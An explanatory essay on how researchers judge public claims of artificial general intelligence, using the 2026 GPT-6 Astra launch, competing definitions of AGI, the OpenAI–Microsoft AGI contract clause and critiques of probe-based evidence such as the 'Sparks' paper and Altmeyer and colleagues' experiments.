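# Public claims to be on a path to artificial general intelligence: how researchers judge them, and what claimants and critics owe if they are wrong

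## What these claims are and who judges them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Researchers and companies have announced many times that they have built it or know how to build it. One such announcement came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists Astra might mark the arrival of AGI. He personally believed the company had reached it, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

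Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed within days, writing that "AGI has arrived." Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was doubtful. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. A week after the briefing, the AGI Society, a scholarly body, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

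### What AGI means

The word "general" distinguishes artificial general intelligence from narrow systems, such as a chess program that can beat every human player but do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the term's history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. It caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks and lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative aimed at those colleagues.

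Early visions of AGI included physical skill. When machines kept struggling to handle objects, Mitchell says, the common meaning narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Brockman's case for Astra relied on this last kind of task, citing the model's skill at operating a user's computer.

People also mix up how broad a system is with how good it is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI was therefore already here. Many people who say "AGI" today mean the stronger idea of superintelligence, or AI that outperforms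 the best humans in virtually every field.

The AGI Society found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and Walsh suspects that there can never be a single test because the intelligence is meant to be general. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* (2026) reports that AGI remains Google DeepMind's guiding ambition, although the term has no universally agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and other organisations use other definitions. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come to a similar view. He called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before Information Age reported on Astra.

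### Five kinds of statement

Announcements about AGI make at least five different assertions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- AGI has arrived. Huang said so, in those words, about Astra.
- We know how to build it. In January 2025 TIME quoted a blog post in which Altman wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI".
- We have a new method that leads there. Brockman made this claim for a method that was no longer new when he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models were "going to go to AGI".
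- This result is a step towards it. Google DeepMind called AlphaGeometry, a program that solves geometry problems, a "milestone" on the way.
- It will come by a given year. Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI before the year was out, as Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) relates.

If a speaker claims to have built AGI, anyone with access to the system can test it once the speaker has said what would count as AGI. A claim to know how to build AGI is about a plan, which outsiders usually cannot see. A claim that a particular method will lead to AGI relies on extrapolation, so the method may stall before reaching AGI even if every measurement behind the claim is correct.

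The claim that a result is a step toward AGI is the easiest to defend, because the result itself is usually real. People dispute whether it leads toward AGI at all. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) raise that objection to AlphaGeometry in *Position*. They argue that Euclidean geometry is a closed system of axioms, and that logical inference programs in a line of work going back to the 1950s could already prove its theorems. A fast geometry solver is good engineering but, in their view, still far from AGI.

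Forecasts at least have a deadline, but Altman's makes him the judge of whether it came true. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, estimated that the company had covered about 80% of the distance, and Infobae rightly objects that no scale exists for measuring that. By contrast, the more than 2,700 AI researchers in a survey cited by TIME collectively gave a 10% chance that AI could outperform humans on most tasks by 2027, provided that science continued without interruption. That forecast has a probability, a criterion and a condition, so an outsider can check it without relying on the forecasters' own judgment.

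Speakers switch between these statements, sometimes within one briefing. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI achieved, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him as writing a few days later that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Brockman, a company officer, thus more or less asserted that AGI had arrived, but OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out.

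OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, explains some of the vagueness of the claim. Under the agreement that TIME described in early 2025, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once AGI existed, so a formal declaration would have had large consequences. The two companies reportedly defined AGI by a profit figure of $100 billion. By September 2026 that constraint was gone, and Siegler concludes that OpenAI no longer had a reason to avoid using the word as marketing. He is being sardonic, but it is hard to name any penalty Brockman would have faced that week for vaguely claiming that AGI had arrived.

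### Claimants and judges

Heads of AI laboratories did not always claim to be on a path to AGI. Ben Goertzel, an early promoter of the idea of AGI, recalls that in the 1990s, when funding and interest in AI had slumped, "people thought you were a nutcase" for proposing to build thinking machines. Today the most prominent claims come from the people who run the largest companies. Academics and corporate researchers make them too. In 2023, a Microsoft team said that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI". Start-ups make such claims to investors, and independent researchers post their own designs online. Forecasters offer a date, usually without a method.

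Some of these people are much more likely to get attention than others. An independent researcher may publish every detail and still find no readers. Altmeyer and colleagues write that the field produces more papers than anyone can follow, and that social media influencers have begun to affect which ones people find and cite.

Traditionally, expert peer reviewers judge a scientific claim before a journal or conference accepts the paper. Claims about AGI now tend to spread before reviewers have judged them. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark posted a preprint, a paper that has not yet gone through review, in which they claimed that language models had learned literal maps of the world. They had used a linear probe, a simple regression that estimates some quantity from a model's internal activity, to recover the latitude and longitude of places. The preprint spread quickly on X, where the reaction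 was mostly excitement and surprise, according to Altmeyer and colleagues. Critics objected at once, and Gurnee and Tegmark made their wording more careful in a revision.

Altmeyer and colleagues' reply to the preprint passed peer review and appeared at a machine learning conference in 2024. They fed noisy coordinates, along with other features and many random ones, into a small untrained neural network, and a linear probe on its output still recovered a rough map of the world. They deliberately made the task easy by including the coordinates in the inputs. The experiment therefore leaves open whether language models have a map in any richer sense, but it does show that a successful probe doesn't prove understanding.

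Most judgments of Astra came faster and in public. Among the first to respond was the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a puzzle-game benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) called ARC-AGI-3. It tested Astra, praised it, and added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Journalists separated Brockman's opinion from his company's claims. The AGI Society took a week, and it noticed that a different and more capable internal model had produced OpenAI's proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, so the solution could not count as evidence about Astra.

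An episode in November 2026 went less well. On Friday the 20th, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) treated the problem as solved. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI business, said that superintelligence had arrived. By Sunday, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, had replied that machines still could not drive at the highest level of autonomy, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. Users responded that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, but nobody in the exchange NDTV reported discussed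 the proof.

Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at the rival laboratory Meta, wrote the same day that "Superintelligence is arriving", as Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reported. Meta is spending heavily to build the same kind of system, so his endorsement counts for less than a competitor's agreement might seem to. Referees commonly need months to check a proof of that importance, but the public argument over what it meant for AI was well under way after two days.

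### Merton's four norms

In 1942 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described four norms that make up the ethos of science. Altmeyer and colleagues judge claims about AGI by these norms. They suspect few academics could recite the norms, but practices such as double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, still rest on them.

Universalism means judging a claim without regard to who makes it. Huang's three words made news in India and Australia because he runs Nvidia, and they came, as the AI researcher Gary Marcus complained, with "no evidence and no definitions". Common ownership, which Merton called "communism", means that scientists share all their findings. Astra's top score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on a special harness (the software that feeds a model tasks and keeps its memory), which rival developers cannot use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims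 we've entered the AGI era*. Disinterestedness means that self-interest does not drive the work, but Brockman was launching a product and Huang's company is a major partner of OpenAI. Organized scepticism means that the community withholds judgement until it has examined a claim with detachment, but Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era when only a limited set of organisations was about to get access to the model.

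Critics can break the same norms. Someone who dismisses a claim because a company president or an unknown amateur made it violates universalism too. Critics also have reputations and rival products to protect. Marcus did better than most on the fourth norm because he judged Astra against a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. Readers may dispute the list, but he stated his criteria and reported that Astra met one or two of them.

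### False alarm and miss

Someone who may have found a route to AGI can 'raise a false alarm by announcing a route that isn't real, or commit a miss by failing to announce one that is. The spurious "sparks" that Altmeyer and colleagues warn about are false alarms. Critics can contribute to both errors, by helping a false claim along or by talking the public out of a true one. One user who replied to LeCun had the second error in mind, and told him that he sounded like the user had in 2024, when the user mocked ChatGPT for failing to count the letters in "strawberry".

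With evidence of a given quality, a stricter standard for speaking produces fewer false alarms but more misses. In elementary decision theory, the break-even point depends on the probability p that the claim is true, the loss F from a false alarm and the loss M from a miss. Speaking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and silence has an expected loss of p × M, so speaking is better when p is greater than F / (F + M). This threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal, 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

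People who say that premature claims ruin the field's credibility assign a high value to F, while people who call silence irresponsible assign a high value to M. The two groups can agree completely about the evidence and still give opposite advice. The calculation is crude because it treats speaking as all or nothing, when a researcher can also tell a few people first or announce a result along with the doubts about it.

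It also assumes that p refers to something definite. Musser observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. If Agüera y Arcas is right, the sceptics of 2023 were responsible for a miss. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, holds that a truly intelligent system would not need the entire internet to learn, and by that standard Brockman raised a false alarm. Agüera y Arcas and Bach are judging the same kind of machine, and no further test of Astra would settle their disagreement until they agreed on what counts as AGI.

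## Working out what is being claimed

Anyone judging whether a claim about AGI is true has to find out what would make it true. Five questions are usually enough to establish this. Is the company speaking, or one of its officers? Which system do they mean? Which definition of AGI are they using? How well must a system perform to meet that definition? What observation would show the claim to be false?

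The speaker matters because a company has to stand behind what it publishes, whereas an officer can always say he was giving his own opinion. Identifying the system stops anyone from crediting it with another system's achievements. The AGI Society points out, for instance, that Astra only formalised and checked the fluid-flow proof.

Definition and threshold need separate questions because speakers often give a definition without a threshold. OpenAI has at times described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans that meant, at which tasks, and with what tools and memory. Nobody can design a test until OpenAI answers those questions. The question about refutation is the most demanding of the five, because a claim that no result could count against gives no information about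 the machine.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Some of Brockman's statements about Astra are much firmer than others. At the briefing on 3 September he said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". His firmest words were "For me personally, I do think we're there." ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* reports that he said this when asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

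The AGI Society attributes that sentence to an interview in the newsletter Stratechery, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, citing The Verge, also places it at the briefing. Thompson (2026) recorded the Stratechery conversation, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, before the launch. 卜's Chinese summary of it, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*, suggests that Brockman was vaguer there, saying that he expected OpenAI to cross most people's threshold for AGI with its previous model, with Astra or with the next one.

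All this gives only limited answers to the five questions. Brockman was speaking for himself. He probably meant Astra, though he might have meant the model before it or the one after. He gave no definition of AGI, and the only threshold he offered was that of most people, whom nobody has surveyed. His remark about what it is not unreasonable to feel can't be wrong, whatever Astra does. His forecast about hindsight will be wrong if most researchers in 2028 date AGI to some other year or still see no AGI. But that is a forecast about researchers' opinions, and they would need their own definition of AGI to form them.

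Huang hedged less, writing "AGI has arrived" without a "personally" or a "might". Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that he was responding to Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come. But a processor count measures the hardware used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

It was also Huang's second such declaration of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The two declarations are hard to reconcile, because Astra's release can't have brought AGI if AGI was already here. Popularity is also an odd measure of intelligence, since plenty of narrow software is popular. The AGI Society's finding that neither man specified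 a definition, a test or a threshold therefore stands, and Huang's earlier declaration makes it harder to guess what he meant.

News reports disagree about whether OpenAI made the claim as a company. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, is firmer than the words reporters quoted from Brockman. Live Science attributes the claim to "OpenAI representatives", but Business Standard found no formal claim in the launch materials. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), from the commentator's newsletter Tech Trenches, adds that those materials never showed how Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI did call Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but this only compares it with other models and could be true of a system far short of AGI.

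OpenAI as a company did not claim in September to have reached AGI. But Brockman's statement was more than a private opinion, because he was presenting the product in his role as the company's president. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he talked about the Microsoft contract instead of saying no. An accurate headline would have said that OpenAI's president personally believes the company has reached AGI, but that the company's documents don't claim this.

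### Definitions and their verdicts

OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as a "highly autonomous" system that does better than people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard splits this into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing every action. The definition leaves open whether "most" means most hours, most wages or most occupations. It doesn't exclude physical work such as nursing, building or cooking, so a model that can only operate a computer would have to reach a majority through other work.

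Johnson objects that "economically valuable" is itself a value judgement, which depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The standard can also change as machines improve, because when they do some kind of work cheaply, its price falls and it may no longer count as valuable under the definition.

OpenAI does have a test that comes close to its definition of AGI. GDPval, published in September 2025, covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The newsletter Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI left GDPval out of both Astra's announcement and its system card, the technical document that describes a model's behaviour and risks. Tech Trenches concedes that the omission doesn't disprove AGI. Even a high score would cover single tasks rather than whole jobs that last for months. Still, GDPval was the obvious place to look for evidence that Astra meets the charter's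 definition, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower on an outside firm's version of the test than its predecessor had.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid that classifies systems by breadth (narrow or general) and performance. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" one the top 1%, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates ChatGPT as an "emerging" general system. Under this scheme, the claim that "AGI has arrived" conveys very little unless it specifies a performance level.

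*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors, proposes scoring AI systems against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, taken from a theory that psychologists built on decades of human test results. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, and AGI is 100%. GPT-4 scored 27%, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored a little under 60%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The separate scores are more useful than the total, because a system at 90% might be slightly weak in every ability, or it might match an educated adult in nine and be unable to store new long-term memories.

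Marcus and Brundage drew up their ten tasks at the end of 2024 as the terms of a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They specified eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, need a professional. Three require work of the standard that wins a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system that did everything except those three would complete only seven tasks, so reaching eight takes at least one achievement at the level of a major prize, and hardly any human being would pass.

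| Definition | What counts as AGI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | None from OpenAI in Astra's launch materials |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | Competence at new tasks without training for them | Leading models of 2023: yes |
| Google DeepMind's levels (2023) | General breadth, with a grade for performance | ChatGPT: "emerging", the lowest grade |
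| Marcus and Brundage (2024) | Eight of ten tasks | Astra: one or two, by Marcus's count |
| Hendrycks and co-authors (2025) | 100% across ten mental abilities | GPT-4: 27% |

People can agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted the leading models of GPT-4's generation as AGI, while Hendrycks and his co-authors gave GPT-4 barely a quarter of the marks. Verdicts on Astra differ in the same way. It can work out the rules of games it has never seen, which is more than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require, but it fails the Marcus–Brundage test by a wide margin.

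### The argument that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made their case in a 2023 essay in Noema magazine. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), a reply by Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, quotes the essay's main claims. Earlier AI systems did the tasks they were trained to do, while large language models can competently do tasks nobody trained them for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig take that to be the line between narrow and general intelligence. They predict that people will one day see these models as "the first true examples of AGI", much as people now see ENIAC, a machine from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison suits their purpose because ENIAC was already general, even though it was slow and its valves kept failing, and every later computer improved on a kind of machine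 that already existed.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, made a similar case in Nature in 2026. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind. No individual has mastered every subject, and people misremember and make things up, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They hold that current language models meet the standard people apply to one another.

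Marcus and Davis argued that the 2023 essay had lowered the standard for AGI. A year earlier, Marcus had written down criteria for AGI for a proposed bet with Elon Musk, after consulting Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term. One criterion was reliability, and the models of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. According to Marcus and Davis, Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who is more optimistic about AI than Marcus, agreed that the standard had been lowered.

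Marcus and Davis also disputed the essay's central claim, that the best models perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in language and that has a measurable result. This claim improves on Brockman's statements because a few good counterexamples can refute it. They supplied several, including reading and understanding a full-length book. Their comparison with graphics chips is weaker. They say these chips were made for video games and turned out to be useful for much else, yet nobody calls a graphics chip AGI. But a graphics chip needs a programmer for each new use, whereas language models surprised people by needing only an ordinary sentence.

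Part of this reply is now out of date. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, so five-digit multiplication no longer seems a sensible threshold. But Astra's success doesn't show that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right about the models of 2023, and the counterexamples were good ones at the time.

It is harder to answer Chen and his co-authors with a list of errors, because they already allow for errors. A better objection is that GPT-5 seems to lack the ability to learn things and retain them. It scored zero for storing new long-term memories on Hendrycks's scale, a gap no healthy adult has. Someone who knows no chemistry can learn some by next month and still know it the month after. The disagreement is then about whether lasting learning is part of general intelligence or a useful addition to it. Chen and his co-authors can reply that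 a person with severe amnesia may still reason well about anything put in front of him. That is a fair reply, but it does little to support a claim that a system can do "most economically valuable work".

Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote at length about why people are reluctant to admit that AGI has arrived, while Marcus and Davis called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". Checking dates can settle such accusations better than arguing can. Anyone judging one should ask whether the critic published the criterion before the system appeared, and whether the critic has changed it since.

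The ARC Prize Foundation kept to its stated standard when it refused to call Astra AGI in September. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote after testing Astra that the foundation had made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, as Live Science reports. Marcus also does fairly well on consistency, because he published the ten tasks long before Astra existed. The weakness of his test is its difficulty, since a system could match nearly everyone alive at nearly everything and still fail the task that requires a Nobel-standard discovery.

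Critics may also change a test for good reasons. A program can pass a test by a method that the test's designers never imagined, and they may then learn that the test measured less than they had hoped, as happened with chess. Critics who replace a test for this reason should say plainly that the machine passed the old one and explain what passing it did not show.

### Whether AGI should be a goal at all

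Some researchers see the disagreement over definitions as a reason to stop organising the field around the term. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) refuse to define AGI because the disagreement is their subject. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar word makes people think they share a goal when they have very different ones in mind. They count at least eight meanings of "general" in machine learning. It can mean that a system handles many tasks, that it handles data it never saw in training, or merely that its performance surprises people.

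Bad science is another of the traps. Researchers can explore a system to see what turns up, or they can test a hypothesis they stated beforehand, and the two kinds of work support different conclusions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that much machine learning research is exploration that researchers present as confirmation. When the hypothesis is as loose as "progress towards AGI", almost any good result can seem to confirm it after the fact.

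They also warn of a "goal lottery", in which money or luck makes a goal popular without much scientific merit. OpenAI's economic definition is one of their examples. Another is the neglect of deep learning, the method behind today's language models, during several decades when industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow handwritten rules. They recommend replacing the single vague goal with specific ones, pursuing several approaches at once, and giving other disciplines and communities a larger role in choosing the goals.

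The deep learning example supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' call for several approaches, but it should also make critics careful. The field was wrong to sideline a method that later worked, and some of the method's early supporters must have sounded grandiose. Researchers can also pursue AGI without the illusion of consensus, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris's group at DeepMind with examining the disagreements openly.

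Their argument concerns what researchers should aim for, so it can't show that a particular claim of AGI is false. It does suggest a quick check, which is to remove the word "AGI" and see what is still being claimed. Removing it from Huang's sentence leaves only "has arrived". Brockman's remarks would still include the claim that Astra can operate a computer well enough to use almost any software without a special connection to it, and anyone with access to Astra can test that.

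### When a contract depends on the word

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on the word "AGI" for almost seven years. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the provision to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would have no commercial rights to technology that counted as AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was far too loose for such a contract, and the companies later adopted a financial one. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported from documents given to investors, OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

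That definition is precise enough for accountants to check, but it measures earnings rather than intelligence. A narrow product with a huge market might earn $100 billion, while a brilliant system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. A good deal depended on the panel's decision:

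- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, so in this case the companies relied on something they could measure.

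OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI under these terms, because a verified declaration would have ended its revenue payments and freed it from Microsoft's exclusive rights. The panel was a sensible protection against a false declaration made for money, but not against OpenAI reaching AGI without declaring it, since the panel would act only after a declaration. The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what standard they would use.

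The provisions did not last much longer. In February 2026 the companies jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. But on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

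The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead, but added "as far as I can tell". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported without qualification that the clause was gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) also reported that no panel remained and that OpenAI had no formal duty to announce AGI if it achieved it. The best confirmation from inside OpenAI is Brockman's remark at the Astra briefing that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". The April announcement does not explain what happened to Microsoft's rights to the research methods, which were to last until the panel's verdict or 2030.

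Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the new terms and "Welcome to the AGI era", and rightly declines to infer a motive from the dates. The Decoder, citing The Information, gives a more ordinary reason for the renegotiation: OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared this would breach the existing contract.

Whatever the motive, the change removed the only known procedure that would have required OpenAI to submit a claim of AGI to outside experts. Under the October terms, a formal declaration in September would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, would have had reason to ask which definition Astra met. OpenAI's charter still promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead, but no outside panel decides when that condition is met.

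## Testing the evidence

No expert panel is left to rule on OpenAI's claims, so outside researchers have to judge them from what the company publishes and from their own tests. The published numbers are often correct, but mistakes are more common in the conclusions about general intelligence drawn from them.

### Sparks and the missing comparison

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on an early, unreleased version of GPT-4. They gave the model unusual tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and judged its answers. In the best-known example, they asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in scientific papers. The drawing was crude but recognisable. When they removed the horn from the code and asked the model to restore it, the model put it on the head.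 The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

In *Erdosgate*, an attack on a later claim by Bubeck about solved mathematics problems, Marcus calls the GPT-4 paper by Bubeck and his colleagues oversold and its conclusion dubious. He has a point, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders couldn't check how closely the tasks resembled something the model had already seen. They also couldn't repeat the tests on the same version. Bubeck and his colleagues admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Their comparison with the older ChatGPT showed that GPT-4 had improved, but a claim about general intelligence also needs to be compared with the best explanation that doesn't involve general intelligence, such as that the model was recombining familiar material.

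The word "incomplete" makes the claim even harder to test. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" listed serious gaps in GPT-4, including poor planning, and still called it an early AGI, so it is hard to say what gap would have ruled that out.

Altmeyer and colleagues used their untrained network to supply the comparison missing from another piece of evidence, Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world. They took the places on Gurnee and Tegmark's list that were in the top ten countries in the FIFA football rankings, and blurred each latitude and longitude by averaging it with random noise. They then fitted their probe, a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients), to the network's activity for some of the places and used it to predict the coordinates of the rest.

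The probe worked because a random network scrambles the information in its inputs but doesn't destroy it, and a regression can partly unscramble it. Other researchers had similarly found in 2016 that the activity of an untrained image network was enough to tell handwritten digits apart.

The noise was milder than "averaging with random noise" suggests. Coordinates run to 180 degrees, and the paper's formula implies a typical error of five degrees at most, so the network received fairly good coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark gave their models only place names. A defender can fairly say that a language model had to learn where Lyon is, whereas the random network was given its approximate location. Altmeyer and colleagues answer that a model trained on much of the internet, including Wikipedia, was also given that information.

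### Inflation in birds

Their second experiment is harder to dismiss. It used FOMC-RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had tuned to sort sentences from the US Federal Reserve into "hawkish" (favouring high interest rates), "dovish" and neutral. Nobody had trained it to predict inflation. Altmeyer and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity as it processed these sentences, compressed the activity to 128 numbers, and fitted linear probes that predicted consumer prices, producer prices and government bond yields. They tested each probe on data it had not seen.

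The probes worked, and those on later layers tended to work best, as Gurnee and Tegmark had found with their maps. Someone looking for signs of general intelligence could have stopped there and claimed that a language model had learned economics from central bankers' words.

Altmeyer and colleagues also compared the probes with a simple statistical model that predicts each indicator from its own past values, and found no significant difference after allowing for variation between test periods. They then tested the probes on invented sentences about prices and matching sentences about birds. A sentence about falling prices might warn of "deflation", while its counterpart warned that the number of doves could drift into "dovelation territory". A probe that had detected an understanding of prices should give the bird sentences about the same prediction as it gives random noise.

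The typical prediction rose for sentences about more birds and fell for sentences about fewer birds, as it did for prices, though somewhat less. The probe seems to have responded largely to words for rising and falling, but the weaker response to birds suggests that the subject also made some difference.

One reasonable objection is that the probe was trained only on sentences from central bankers, so it had no chance to learn that birds are irrelevant. The model might distinguish doves from prices in some part of its activity that the probe didn't use. The bird sentences therefore discredit the probe as evidence of understanding, but they don't establish what the model understands. FOMC-RoBERTa is also much smaller than the models Gurnee and Tegmark studied.

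### AGI as the alternative hypothesis

Altmeyer and colleagues draw a general rule from this. In statistics, the null hypothesis is the unexciting explanation that researchers must rule out before accepting the alternative. They say that AGI is always the alternative, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims it. The null hypothesis here is that the output merely results from an algorithm absorbing qualities of its training data.

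Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after a result equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the result if the claim is true and divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, someone might start with a 10% belief that a model understands geography. If a probe would succeed 95% of the time with understanding and 90% of the time without it, success raises that belief only to about 10.5%. If the probe would succeed only 5% of the time without understanding, success raises the belief to about 68%. These numbers are invented, but they show why researchers should also test an untrained network. That test helps estimate how often the probe would succeed without understanding, which an excited researcher tends not to ask about.

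They offer three recommendations for research papers:

- Researchers should discuss their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, if necessary in a section on limitations.
- They should draw no conclusions about AGI without a strong hypothesis test, meaning one that the claim could easily have failed.
- The field should define "intelligence" and "AGI" more precisely and agree in public how to measure them, with room for independent reviewers and outside auditors.

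They also want researchers to challenge one another's results in organised exercises, and to credit people for specific contributions, including finding errors, as open-source programmers do. This is sensible advice, but a company launching a product has little reason to follow it.

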